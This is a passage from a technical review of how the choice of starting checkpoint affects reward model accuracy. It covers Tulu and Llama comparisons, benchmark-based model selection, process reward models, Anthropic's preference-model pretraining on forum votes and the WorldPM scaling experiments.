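The SFT checkpoint scores slightly higher than the other Tulu checkpoints on either dataset alone, but slightly lower on both together. Llama Instruct scores higher than all three Tulu checkpoints in every column. At 70 billion parameters, a reward model initialized from Llama Instruct averaged 76.1, compared with 72.2 for one initialized from Tulu SFT.

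### Why the rankings disagree

There is disagreement over whether Llama Instruct or Tulu SFT is the better starting point, and over whether the later Tulu stages hurt.

Among the comparisons of Llama Instruct with Tulu SFT, only the regression result of Ahrabian and colleagues favors Tulu SFT, by one point. In their Bradley-Terry runs, Llama Instruct leads by 6.6 points. In RewardBench 2, it leads by 3.8 to 5.9 points, depending on the training data. The choice of benchmark can't explain the difference, because Malik and colleagues also ran some of their reward models on the original RewardBench, and Llama Instruct led there too. With both datasets, two reward models trained from Llama Instruct scored 88.6 and 88.9, and the one from Tulu SFT scored 85.9. With the Tulu mix alone, the gap was about ten points. Llama Instruct therefore looks like the more accurate starting point for training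 with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The later Tulu stages are harder to judge because the ranking of two reward models from Malik and colleagues depends on the benchmark. On the original RewardBench, the model started from Tulu SFT scored 85.9 and the one started from the final Tulu checkpoint scored 83.7, the same direction that Ahrabian's group found. On RewardBench 2, the model started from Tulu SFT scored lower, 67.9 to 68.7. The two benchmarks weight skills differently, and nearly half of the original RewardBench's pairs test reasoning.

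Noise is another possible explanation. Neither paper reports an average over repeated runs for each checkpoint, but the list of reward models that Malik's group used for policy training includes two pairs with identical listed settings. The scores within those pairs differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points. The Tulu checkpoints differ from one another by 0 to 1.5 points in each column of the table above. The limited number of test prompts adds uncertainty too. An average near 68 on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points if each prompt is treated as an independent draw. Comparing two reward models on the same prompts cancels part of that error, but a gap of half a point is still very weak evidence that one model is better.

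Tuning changes scores by much more than any of these gaps between checkpoints. Starting from Tulu SFT and training on the Tulu mix, Malik and colleagues got scores from 49.8 to 63.5 by changing only the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They also ran most of their early tuning on that checkpoint. Reporting the best run favors whichever checkpoint got the most attempts, which could account for Tulu SFT's small lead on the separate datasets. Llama Instruct's win is more convincing because it won with less tuning.

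The amount of data may matter as well. Ahrabian and colleagues list their small dataset as a limitation and say that some models might behave differently with more data. In RewardBench 2, the SFT checkpoint's lead disappears when both datasets are combined, which fits that suggestion, although the changes are too small to prove it.

In PPO runs by Malik's group, it made no visible difference whether the reward model was initialized from the SFT or the final Tulu checkpoint. Policies trained against two reward models initialized from the final checkpoint averaged 59.8 and 59.9, close to the 60.4 for Tulu SFT on the same data. Reward models initialized from Llama Instruct were more accurate, but they did not produce better Tulu policies.

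### Why post-training might help

No study has directly tested any of the explanations below by changing the suspected cause and holding everything else fixed. The evidence for them is the pattern of gains across categories.

The simplest possible explanation is format. Reward models for chat read conversations in a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn. Researchers usually use the starting model's own template, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) did for three starting models. A chat model has seen its template in all of its post-training data, but a base model has to learn what the markers mean during reward model training, from a limited number of pairs. A direct test would train a base model on the same pairs written as plain text, which neither study did. The category scores suggest that format isn't the main cause. The reward model from the Llama base scored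 93.9 on ordinary chat in the Ahrabian study, and a model that hadn't learned the markers should have scored poorly there too.

Exposure to refusals fits the results better. In a safety test, the right answer to a dangerous request is usually a polite refusal, which looks like a failure to help. Examples of assistants declining requests are rare in web text but common in post-training data. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the large gains on safety and hard chat, which is that post-training shows the model a lot of similar material.

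The RewardBench 2 results add some indirect support, because the preference data can supply the same skill. On safety, the reward model from Tulu SFT scored 81.1 after training on the Tulu mix and 88.0 after training on the Skywork mix. That difference is about as large as the one between starting from the Llama base and starting from Tulu SFT when both datasets are available. Data and checkpoint seem to be partial substitutes, so the checkpoint should matter most to a developer whose preference pairs contain few refusals. Qwen is an exception, since the reward model from its Instruct model scored 3.3 points lower on safety than the one from its base model.

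Malik and colleagues' more general explanation is that whatever a model learns in post-training carries over to the reward model built on it. For example, starting from the Instruct model instead of the base model raised the score from 36.2 to 44.4 for both Llama and Qwen on the domain that tests precise instruction following, such as avoiding a certain letter. The domain has only 160 prompts, so each gain amounts to about 13 prompts. Still, both families improved on a skill their Instruct models had been specifically trained on, which is suggestive evidence for the explanation.

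These results seem to conflict with the InstructGPT work, where Ouyang and colleagues found similar reward model performance whether they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. The findings may still be compatible, because they reported no separate scores for categories like safety and misleading chat answers, where post-training helps most, and RewardBench did not yet exist.

### Why later stages might hurt

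Ahrabian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DPO and reinforcement learning focus a model on human preferences and slightly degrade its other abilities. They found it odd that the reward model built on Tulu 3's last stage declined in reasoning, since that stage trains on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics. They point out that most of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are code, so a gain in mathematics might not show.

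RewardBench 2 gives a cleaner comparison because it scores mathematics separately. The final Tulu checkpoint scored no higher on mathematics than the DPO checkpoint, whether with the Tulu mix (61.7 against 63.4), the Skywork mix (57.9 for both) or the two combined (61.7 against 62.8). In this case, training a model to solve mathematics problems did not make it better at scoring other models' solutions.

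Those scores fell in some domains and rose in others. With both datasets, going from SFT to the later checkpoints lowered scores by three to four points on safety and on focus, the domain that tests whether an answer stays on topic. It raised them by two to three points on factuality and by four to five on mathematics. Malik and colleagues say these shifts match the strengths of the post-trained models themselves. On this evidence, whether a benchmark average goes up or down depends on which skills it includes.

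Reinforcement learning may also narrow a model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers reported that their policy lost variety during reinforcement learning and at one point strongly favored summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects". They therefore began each round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model. None of these experiments tested whether a narrowed policy makes a worse reward model. The OpenAI researchers also tried starting each new reward model from the previous one and training it only on newly collected data. This saved compute, but they couldn't tell whether it was better or worse.

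Reusing data could also hurt, since the DPO checkpoint had already been trained on the Tulu mix. If reuse hurts, the DPO checkpoint should trail the SFT checkpoint by more on the Tulu mix than on the Skywork mix. It does, by 1.5 points versus 0.7, but both gaps are close to the difference between two runs with the same settings.

### Predicting a good starting model from public benchmark scores

Trying 40 starting models is too expensive for most teams, so Ahrabian and colleagues asked whether a model's published test scores predict how good a reward model it will make. They collected scores on about 30 common benchmarks from the reports of four model families, and added the number of parameters and pretraining tokens.

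Many benchmarks correlated with reward model accuracy at 0.8 or above. The strongest correlation was with ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool them. With 40 models, any correlation above roughly 0.32 is statistically significant, and most of the benchmarks exceeded that.

A high correlation turned out to be a weak guide to the best model. The researchers measured this with a quantity they call coverage:

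$$C(k) = \frac{|T_{benchmark}(k) \cap T_{reward}(k)|}{k}$$

Here $T_{benchmark}(k)$ is the set of the top $k$ models on the benchmark and $T_{reward}(k)$ is the set of the top $k$ starting models for a reward model. If the two top-five lists share two models, coverage at five is 0.4. Many benchmarks fell below that level, and ANLI's coverage was fairly low near the top. A benchmark can still have a high correlation, because the pool ranges from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and almost any test separates the weak models from the strong ones. But a developer has already ruled out the weak models and needs help choosing among the last few.

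Combining benchmarks worked better than relying on one. The team fitted a regression that drives the weights of uninformative inputs to zero, which left five: two tests of writing short programs (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), one of toxic language (ToxiGen), one of following checkable instructions (IFEval), and the number of parameters. The four benchmarks resemble RewardBench's own categories. Averaged over the top five to top ten, the combination had 18% higher coverage than the most correlated single benchmark.

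That improvement is probably overstated. The researchers chose the regression's settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on models left out of the fit. But they then fitted the final version on all 40 models and appear to have compared coverage on those same 40. A fairer test would rank models released afterward.

They also tried adding information about pretraining data, which most publishers keep secret. They took a million documents from five public sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and measured the probability each model assigned to the opening of each document, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Adding the average for each source cut the regression's mean error from 3.2% to 1.7%, but the regression then had ten inputs for only 40 models, so it could easily have overfit.

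A developer who cares about one skill may be able to choose a starting checkpoint by its benchmark score on that skill. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a reward model from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, ahead of those from two models ten times its size, Llama 70B Instruct (69.9) and Tulu 70B SFT (67.8). Malik and colleagues connect this to Qwen's known strength in mathematics. Model families also differ in the values their reward models express, so accuracy isn't the only criterion.

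### What happens with much more data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared fewer starting models but trained them on far more data. They mainly wanted to build better preference data. People verified a small set of pairs, and language models used these as examples to label many more. Filtering cut the 40 million pairs to 26 million, and the team trained eight reward models on those with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

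| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

A reward model initialized from Llama 3.2 3B and trained on a small dataset scored 56.9 on RewardBench, almost 14 points behind its Qwen counterpart. One trained with the same loss on 26 million curated pairs scored 93.0, less than half a point behind a newer, slightly larger Qwen model. The Qwen generations differ, so this is not a clean replication, but it suggests that the large gaps between families of small models came mostly from too little data and unstable training.

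Some gaps remain, including Llama's lead at 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues measured 84.1 for Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 78.4 for the one built on Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues compare model families and sizes, not base and chat versions of the same model, so their results can't show whether the 7.9-point gap between Llama's base and Instruct models would persist at this scale.

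Public leaderboards don't help much in comparing starting checkpoints either. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench descended from the same starting model or had trained on very similar data. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks.

Research on reward modeling methods mostly starts from chat checkpoints without testing that choice. *ResponseRank* (2025), on learning from how strongly people prefer an answer, starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and two Qwen3 models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. Using the same starting model for the old and new methods is good practice for comparing methods, but it adds no evidence about the choice of checkpoint. Neither Ahrabian's group nor Malik's included another possible starting point,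 a reward model already pretrained on comparisons.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and most of the published work on them concerns mathematics. They have to detect a wrong algebraic move in the middle of a long argument, so mathematical skill seems to matter more than conversational style.

*Stop Summation* (2025) chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B for its strong performance in mathematics, replaced its final layer with a scoring head and trained it on PRM800K, a public set of human-labelled solution steps. When the resulting reward model selected among 1,024 sampled answers per question, it got 62.6% right on the MATH problem set, compared with 58.1% for an earlier reward model of similar size. On the easier GSM8K problems it did slightly worse, with 91.6% against 93.0%. The two reward models also differ in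 data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mathematical checkpoint caused the gain on MATH.

There is less agreement on whether to start from a base or an instruct version. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on two public step datasets to make comparison models. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts from a 1.5B mathematics base model because its method needs no supervised fine-tuning data. Neither paper reports training a base model and its instruct version on the same step labels, the comparison that would settle the question.

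Even a well-designed experiment comparing these checkpoints would have to tune the hyperparameters for each one separately. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a reward model started from Qwen3 4B used ten times the learning rate of those started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

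## The first experiments on preference-model pretraining

The reward models compared so far were trained directly from a language-model checkpoint on preference pairs for their target tasks. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an intermediate stage, preference-model pretraining (PMP), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In PMP, the model first trains on comparisons drawn from internet users' votes on answers and their reversals of bad edits. It is then fine-tuned on a small set of pairs for the target task.

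### A stage between plain text and human labels

The base models in this study had trained on 400 billion tokens of plain text, but careful human comparisons are far scarcer. A reward model that starts directly from a base model has to learn a lot from those few comparisons. Its scalar head starts from random numbers, and next-token prediction did not train it to judge a whole passage as good or bad. It has to learn that general skill as well as the labelers' particular taste. PMP is meant to teach the general skill with cheap data, so that the expensive labels can be used to teach the particular taste.

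| Stage | Training data | Amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | General text | 400 billion tokens | Next-token prediction |
| PMP | Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, reverted vandalism on Wikipedia | Millions of pairs | Bradley-Terry |
| Fine-tuning | Pairs for one task | 500 or 5,000 pairs in the main comparisons | Bradley-Terry |

The fine-tuning sets are deliberately small because the experiments measure sample efficiency, the accuracy a reward model reaches with a given number of human-labelled pairs. Effects on sample efficiency are easiest to see when labels are few.

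### How votes and reverts become pairs

On Stack Exchange, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues turned this into a score for each answer:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\left(\log_2(1+v)\right) + a$$

Here $v$ is the number of upvotes, and $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a negative vote count gets a score of −1. Take an invented question with four answers:

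| Answer | Votes | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Yes | 5 |
| B | 4 | No | 2 |
| C | 3 | No | 2 |
| D | −2 | No | −1 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, but B and C tie, so the question yields up to five usable pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which answer scored higher, so the logarithm doesn't reduce the influence of very popular answers. Together with the rounding, it discards pairs whose vote counts are close. The bonus for acceptance can also outweigh votes. An accepted answer with 5 votes scores 4 and beats an unaccepted one with 10 votes, which scores 3.

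Reddit comments are paired in much the same way, and votes decide which of the two counts as better. The Wikipedia pairs come from edits that editors reverted as suspected vandalism, with the restored text preferred over the vandalized one. Telling those two apart is presumably much easier than telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

None of these people were judging an AI assistant. A Stack Exchange vote often reflects whether an answer works, but Reddit votes also go to jokes, popular opinions and whoever commented first. This mismatch matters less in PMP data than in the final training data, because fine-tuning can correct the preferences the model learned in PMP. How easily it did so depended on the form of the pairs.

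### Binarization

The obvious way to use a forum pair is to train the model to score A above B, which is a ranked pair. Askell and colleagues got better results after converting each ranked pair into two new ones, a step they call binarization. The pair "A over B" becomes:

- GOOD:A over BAD:A
- BAD:B over GOOD:B

GOOD and BAD are labels that the researchers put in front of the text. Each new pair contains a single answer, shown once with each label, and the model has to give the higher score to the version with the correct label. The loss for the original pair is now the sum of two Bradley-Terry terms:

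$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r(\text{BAD:A})-r(\text{GOOD:A})}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{\,r(\text{GOOD:B})-r(\text{BAD:B})}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives GOOD:A a score of 0.9 and BAD:A a score of 0.1. The probability of the right label is then 0.69, and the first term is 0.37. If the model gives BAD:B a score of 0.3 and GOOD:B a score of 0.5, the wrong label scores slightly higher, so the probability of the right label is 0.45 and the second term is 0.80.

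Adding 10 to both of B's scores changes neither term, although both versions of B now score far above both versions of A. With the ranked pair, the same change would produce a very large loss. The binarized loss therefore trains the model to tell whether a text deserves the label in front of it, but not to rank different texts against each other.

Binarization also discards some information. In the table above, answer B loses to A but beats D, so a ranking can consistently place it in the middle. After binarization, B is labeled BAD in one pair and GOOD in the other, and the best the model can do for these two pairs is to give each label a probability of one half. An answer that wins one comparison and loses three pulls the model toward a probability of one quarter for GOOD. The model learns roughly how often a text of this kind wins, which is less specific than learning which of two answers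 to the same question is better.

### The unscrambling explanation

It is a little surprising that pretraining on binary discrimination, where each example is simply good or bad, worked better than pretraining on ranked pairs. The same paper found that, as a final training objective, ranked preference modeling did much better than imitation learning, which trains a model only to reproduce good examples, while binary discrimination did about as well as imitation.

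Askell and colleagues favor the explanation that a ranking learned in PMP can interfere with fine-tuning. Ranked pairs teach the model to order texts as forum voters would. If the fine-tuning task calls for a different order, the model must first unlearn the old one using scarce labelled pairs.

Suppose, for example, that forum voters prefer jokes to long detailed answers, long answers to short correct ones, and all of these to wrong ones. Labelers who judge summaries might prefer short correct texts, then long ones, then jokes, then wrong ones. The two orders disagree on three of the six possible pairs, so a model that learned the forum order in ranked PMP starts fine-tuning with those three backward. A model trained on binarized pairs must still learn to recognize jokes, length and errors, but its loss doesn't require it to rank the four kinds of text.

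The researchers supported the idea with a test on synthetic data whose ordering they scrambled. Real forum answers have no known true order, so nobody can measure how far fine-tuning on summaries contradicts a Reddit ranking. With synthetic data, the experimenter sets how far pretraining and fine-tuning disagree. Such a test can show that having to unscramble an ordering hurts performance under controlled conditions, but not how much of the difference on real forum data this explains. Binarization also doubles the number of pairs and replaces a choice between two answers with a judgment of one, and these changes could also contribute. The explanation would gain support if ranked PMP worked better than binary PMP on tasks whose labelers agree with forum voters.

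### The added language-modelling loss and the end-of-context token

Askell and colleagues made two smaller changes to the standard setup. First, they added a language-modelling loss to the preference loss, so the model kept predicting next tokens while it learned to score. The model therefore needs its unembedding as well as the scalar head, whereas developers usually discard the unembedding when they build a reward model. The extra loss probably protects the model's language ability. A comparison between two 300-token answers provides one training target for the preference loss, while next-token prediction on the same text provides hundreds. With only 500 comparisons, a large model can fit the outcomes in ways that damage its language ability, and the language-modelling loss penalizes that damage.

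The second change was to append a special end-of-context token to every sample and read the score at that token. Bai and colleagues kept this practice for the 2022 assistant and say that it appears to improve the reward model's performance. One likely reason is that a token used nowhere else gives the model a fixed place to sum up the answer. Without it, the last position might hold a period, a closing bracket or half a word, and the hidden state there would also have to predict what comes next.

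### Transfer to summaries, stories and ethics questions

The experiments covered models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After PMP, the team fine-tuned each model on seven tasks, using either 500 or 5,000 pairs. The control was a model of the same size that went straight from language-model pretraining to fine-tuning.

One task used OpenAI's summarization data, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Another was HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short description of everyday events. The other five came from a benchmark of ethical judgment and cover justice, duties, virtues, utilitarian comparisons and common-sense morality. Few of these tasks resemble a Stack Exchange debate about why a program crashes, so they were a fair test of whether PMP teaches something general.

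PMP improved accuracy on these tasks, but only for models above about a billion parameters. This threshold is rough because Anthropic's seven model sizes increase by a factor of roughly four each time, and only the top three, at about 3, 13 and 52 billion parameters, lie above it. A laboratory that tried PMP only on models of a few hundred million parameters would have concluded that it doesn't work.

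The paper does not establish why small models fail to benefit. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models fine-tuned more effectively and forgot much less of their previous training, so small models may lose what PMP taught them as soon as fine-tuning begins. Or they may never learn anything from forum votes that is general enough to carry over. Measuring a small model's accuracy on held-out forum pairs before and after fine-tuning would help tell the two explanations apart.

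The benefit was also smaller with 5,000 fine-tuning pairs than with 500, as one would expect if PMP mostly teaches things that a model could also learn from enough labelled data. The gain therefore depends on how many labelled pairs a developer has.

Askell and colleagues plot the overall gain from PMP but do not state its size in the text. They do report that binarized PMP beat ranked PMP by about 5 percentage points of accuracy at 500 pairs and about 2 points at 5,000. If ranked PMP was no worse than skipping the stage, the full benefit of binarized PMP was at least that large. Five points is a lot for a reward model, because labelers' disagreements often keep accuracy on human preferences in the 70s.

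### Human-written and model-written bad answers

In the forum pairs, people wrote both the better and the worse text. The team also tried pairs in which a person wrote the good answer and a language model wrote the bad one. These pairs don't require votes, so anyone with a collection of decent human writing can make as many as they like by having a model respond to the same prompts and labeling its responses as worse.

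Pretraining on the model-written bad answers transferred better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summarization, likely because a reward model that has learned what machine text looks like has an advantage on both. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and models also wrote most of the summaries that OpenAI's labelers compared.

That advantage is also a reason for caution. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only answers that a model wrote, so the ability to spot machine text helps little in choosing among them. It could even do harm, because the policy would earn reward for imitating the surface of human writing. The language model of 2021 was also much weaker than current ones, so automatically labeling the human answer as better would often be wrong today.

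Another limitation of all seven tasks is that the test pairs came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning pairs. A model fine-tuned on 500 summary comparisons, for example, was tested on more comparisons of the same kind. The experiments test transfer from forum votes to a task, but they give little evidence of how the finished reward model would handle unfamiliar prompts. They also give no direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because Askell and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs and did not train a policy against these reward models.

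### PMP in Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Bai and colleagues did train policies. They reused the 2021 setup, with the same model sizes and the same three sources of PMP comparisons. They used up to 1,024 tokens per sample in both PMP and fine-tuning, but raised the limit to 2,048 when fine-tuning the final assistant's reward model. The learning rate was ten times lower in fine-tuning than in PMP, which makes sense because PMP may change the model considerably, while fine-tuning should adjust the result without erasing it.

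PMP adds little compute for a developer who already has the base model and a dump of forum data. Binarization turns each forum pair into two pairs, or four sequences. At up to 1,024 tokens per sequence, a million forum pairs come to at most 4.1 billion tokens, about 1% of the 400 billion used in language-model pretraining.

It is hard to tell from the 2022 paper whether PMP was worth even that, because Bai and colleagues report no reward model trained without it. They call their procedure simpler than those of comparable projects, and list human feedback collection, preference modeling and RLHF as the only steps they believe are essential. PMP might count as part of preference modeling, but the list gives little reason to think they considered it decisive.

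The 2021 gains also may not have carried over in full. The main set of human feedback in 2022 contained about 140,000 comparisons, 96,000 about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmlessness. That is 28 times the 5,000 pairs in the larger 2021 fine-tuning set, and the benefit of PMP was already smaller with 5,000 pairs than with 500. If it kept shrinking at a similar pace, PMP may have contributed very little with the full 2022 dataset.

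Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their helpfulness reward models. It predicts 72% for a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 human comparisons. Multiplying the number of comparisons by $k$ adds $1.5 \log k$ points, and multiplying the number of parameters by $k$ adds $0.7 \log k$ points. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the human data adds about one point of accuracy, and ten times as much data adds about 3.5 points. At that rate, a developer would need about 28 times as many labels to gain the 5 points that binarization provided at 500 pairs, and nearly four times as many to gain the 2 points it provided at 5,000. This conversion is crude because the formula describes dialogue data near 80,000 comparisons, while the 5 and 2 points come from other tasks with far fewer. It still shows why a few points from free data looked attractive to a team that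 was paying for every comparison.

The formula can't isolate PMP's contribution because every model behind it had gone through PMP. The lack of models without PMP also makes another result in the paper hard to interpret. On OpenAI's summarization data, accuracy did not rise smoothly with model size, and the trend seemed to change abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. But PMP could also explain the change, since that range includes one billion parameters, the size above which PMP started to help in the 2021 experiments, which included summarization. Testing models without PMP would show whether the abrupt change disappears.

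### What forum votes may have taught Anthropic's reward models

Two other observations in the 2022 paper might reflect PMP. Bai and colleagues compared how much probability their finished policies assigned to popular and unpopular answers on Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network. The policies favored the popular answers by a wider margin than a plain language model fine-tuned on code. The policies may have learned the voters' preferences from the reward models, which had trained on Stack Exchange votes during PMP. Training on general helpfulness may also have carried over to programming, which rarely appeared in the crowdworkers' comparisons.

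The other observation concerns the reward model's errors on Anthropic's small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three items. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was fluent, detailed and subtly false. In the most extreme case, about how American presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred an explanation with errors in it to a reply saying the assistant didn't know.

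Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model scored these test answers wrongly because people had written them, while its training data contained only text from models. That is true of the fine-tuning data but not of PMP, which used forum text written by people. PMP could even have made the error more likely. Forum users seldom post that they don't know the answer, and such posts seldom get votes, so millions of forum pairs would teach a model to prefer a thorough answer to one that admits not knowing. Nobody tested this, and the crowdworkers could have had the same effect, since they did little fact-checking and often chose responses with links that didn't work.

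### PMP as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning

In both papers, PMP starts from a base model, and the 2021 experiments measured its benefit against a base model without PMP. Neither paper includes a reward model initialized from an SFT model. There was little reason to run that comparison at the time, since InstructGPT appeared after the 2021 study and Anthropic's pipeline had no SFT stage. Developers now have a good reason to want it, because in experiments by Ahrabian's and Malik's groups, post-trained checkpoints made more accurate reward models than base models did, by about 3 to 11 points.

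The benefits of PMP and SFT could overlap or add up. Both show the model many answers to questions before it sees any human-labelled pairs, and if that exposure is what helps, a developer who starts from an SFT model already has most of the benefit. But SFT data usually contains only good answers, while every forum comparison also includes a worse text, so PMP might teach the model how replies go wrong in addition to what it learned from SFT about helpful ones. PMP on top of a chat model could also do damage by pulling it back toward the style and habits of forum posts. For example, forum votes are unlikely to reinforce a chat model's learned refusal of dangerous requests.

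An experiment to settle this would need to train four reward models at each model size, starting from a base model and an SFT model, each with and without PMP. It would also need to repeat the comparison with several amounts of human data, since the 2021 results suggest that any gain fades as the number of labels grows.

Base models have also changed since 2021. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as Anthropic used for its 2021 models, and a current 8-billion-parameter model is much more capable than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was. PMP helped larger models more in 2021, so today's stronger models might benefit more from training on forum votes. But pretraining may already have taught them enough about good and bad answers that the votes add little. *WorldPM* (2025) revisited the question with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

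## Preference-model pretraining at 15 million comparisons

The 2021 experiments at Anthropic fine-tuned on at most 5,000 pairs and did not examine the effect of adding more forum data. In *WorldPM*, published in May 2025, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University addressed both gaps. They pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million forum pairs. They then fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on datasets of up to 800,000 pairs, and trained a policy against a reward model pretrained on the forum data.

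### Pairs from net votes

The researchers collected posts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post they drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the reply with the higher net vote as preferred. On Stack Exchange, an asker's acceptance counted as one extra upvote.

Unlike Anthropic's rounded logarithm, this rule keeps pairs whose vote counts are close. It also gives acceptance less weight, so an accepted answer with 5 votes now ranks below an unaccepted one with 10.

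A one-vote lead looks like weak evidence of quality, so the team sorted pairs by the size of the lead and trained a separate 7B model on each group. It concluded that the size of the lead makes no real difference. That is fair for most benchmarks, but on RewardBench the model trained on leads of one or two votes scored 79.9, while the other three scored between 84.2 and 85.5. On RM-Bench, scores fell from 75.2 for the smallest leads to 71.1 for the largest. With one run per group, it's hard to say whether either pattern is real.

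Much of the archive yielded no pairs because most posts had only one reply and many replies had no votes. All the usable Stack Exchange data came to 15 million pairs, or about 30 billion tokens.

### Stack Exchange against Reddit and Quora

Before the large runs, the team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks. One of them, RMB, has pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness that GPT-4 labelled and people checked. The team included ArmoRM, a published 8B reward model, for reference.

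| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, correctness | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 60.2 |

Stack Exchange beat the other two forums on every benchmark and also beat ArmoRM on human votes and RMB. Reddit scored 55.1 on human votes, not far above guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to quality control, since Stack Exchange's moderators remove replies with little content.

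A filtering experiment supports that explanation. The team scored the pairs with an existing 72B Qwen reward model and dropped those where it disagreed with the voters. Quora's RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4, while Stack Exchange's rose only from 84.4 to 84.9. So Quora has plenty of usable comparisons mixed with many misleading ones.

The researchers nevertheless decided against filtering. They trained models on only the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter rejected, and these scored 15.8 and 20.3 on RewardBench, far below the 50 expected from guessing. The rejected votes therefore consistently favor what the benchmark counts as the worse answer, which random noise would not do. The team regards these votes as real human preferences and worries that a filter would teach the new model the filter's own taste. That worry is reasonable for a project that wants to learn what forum users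 like, but a developer who wants a good reward model for an assistant would probably filter, at least for Quora.

The odd result in the table is that a model trained only on votes on mathematics questions predicted human votes in ordinary chats as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Training on Stack Overflow alone, or on the 170 or so smaller boards alone, also made little difference. The rows for Stack Overflow and the mathematics board have identical scores on two of the five benchmarks, so some scores may have been miscopied. The researchers infer that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. The starting checkpoint could also explain the result, because all these runs began from the same Qwen2.5 7B. That model may already have been able to tell a helpful reply from a poor one and needed only some consistent comparisons to turn that ability into a score. Nobody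 has run the experiment with several starting checkpoints, which would help separate these explanations.

### Which tests improved with more pairs

For the main runs, the team trained only on Stack Exchange data, making one pass through it with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of about 10,000 pairs, for 1,536 updates. Liu and colleagues later adopted the same learning rate and a batch size of 10,240 for Skywork-Reward-V2.

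The evidence for such a large batch is weak. The team compared batches from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, always for 256 updates, and found that larger was better. But a run with 40,000 pairs per update also trains on 16 times as much data as one with 2,500, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of more data.

The researchers measured progress by the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets, none from Stack Exchange. They looked for a power law, in which every doubling of the training data cuts the loss by the same proportion. Loss is stricter than accuracy because it can rise while accuracy stays flat, as when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The researchers sorted the test sets into three kinds.

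| Kind of test | What the pairs test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Spotting planted errors and polished answers that are off topic or incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | Correct against incorrect answers in code, mathematics, science and instruction following | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
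| Subjective (3 sets) | Preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

The adversarial result suggests that some reward models score polished wrong answers too highly because they were trained on too few comparisons. This is useful to developers because a policy in reinforcement learning tends to find such weaknesses.

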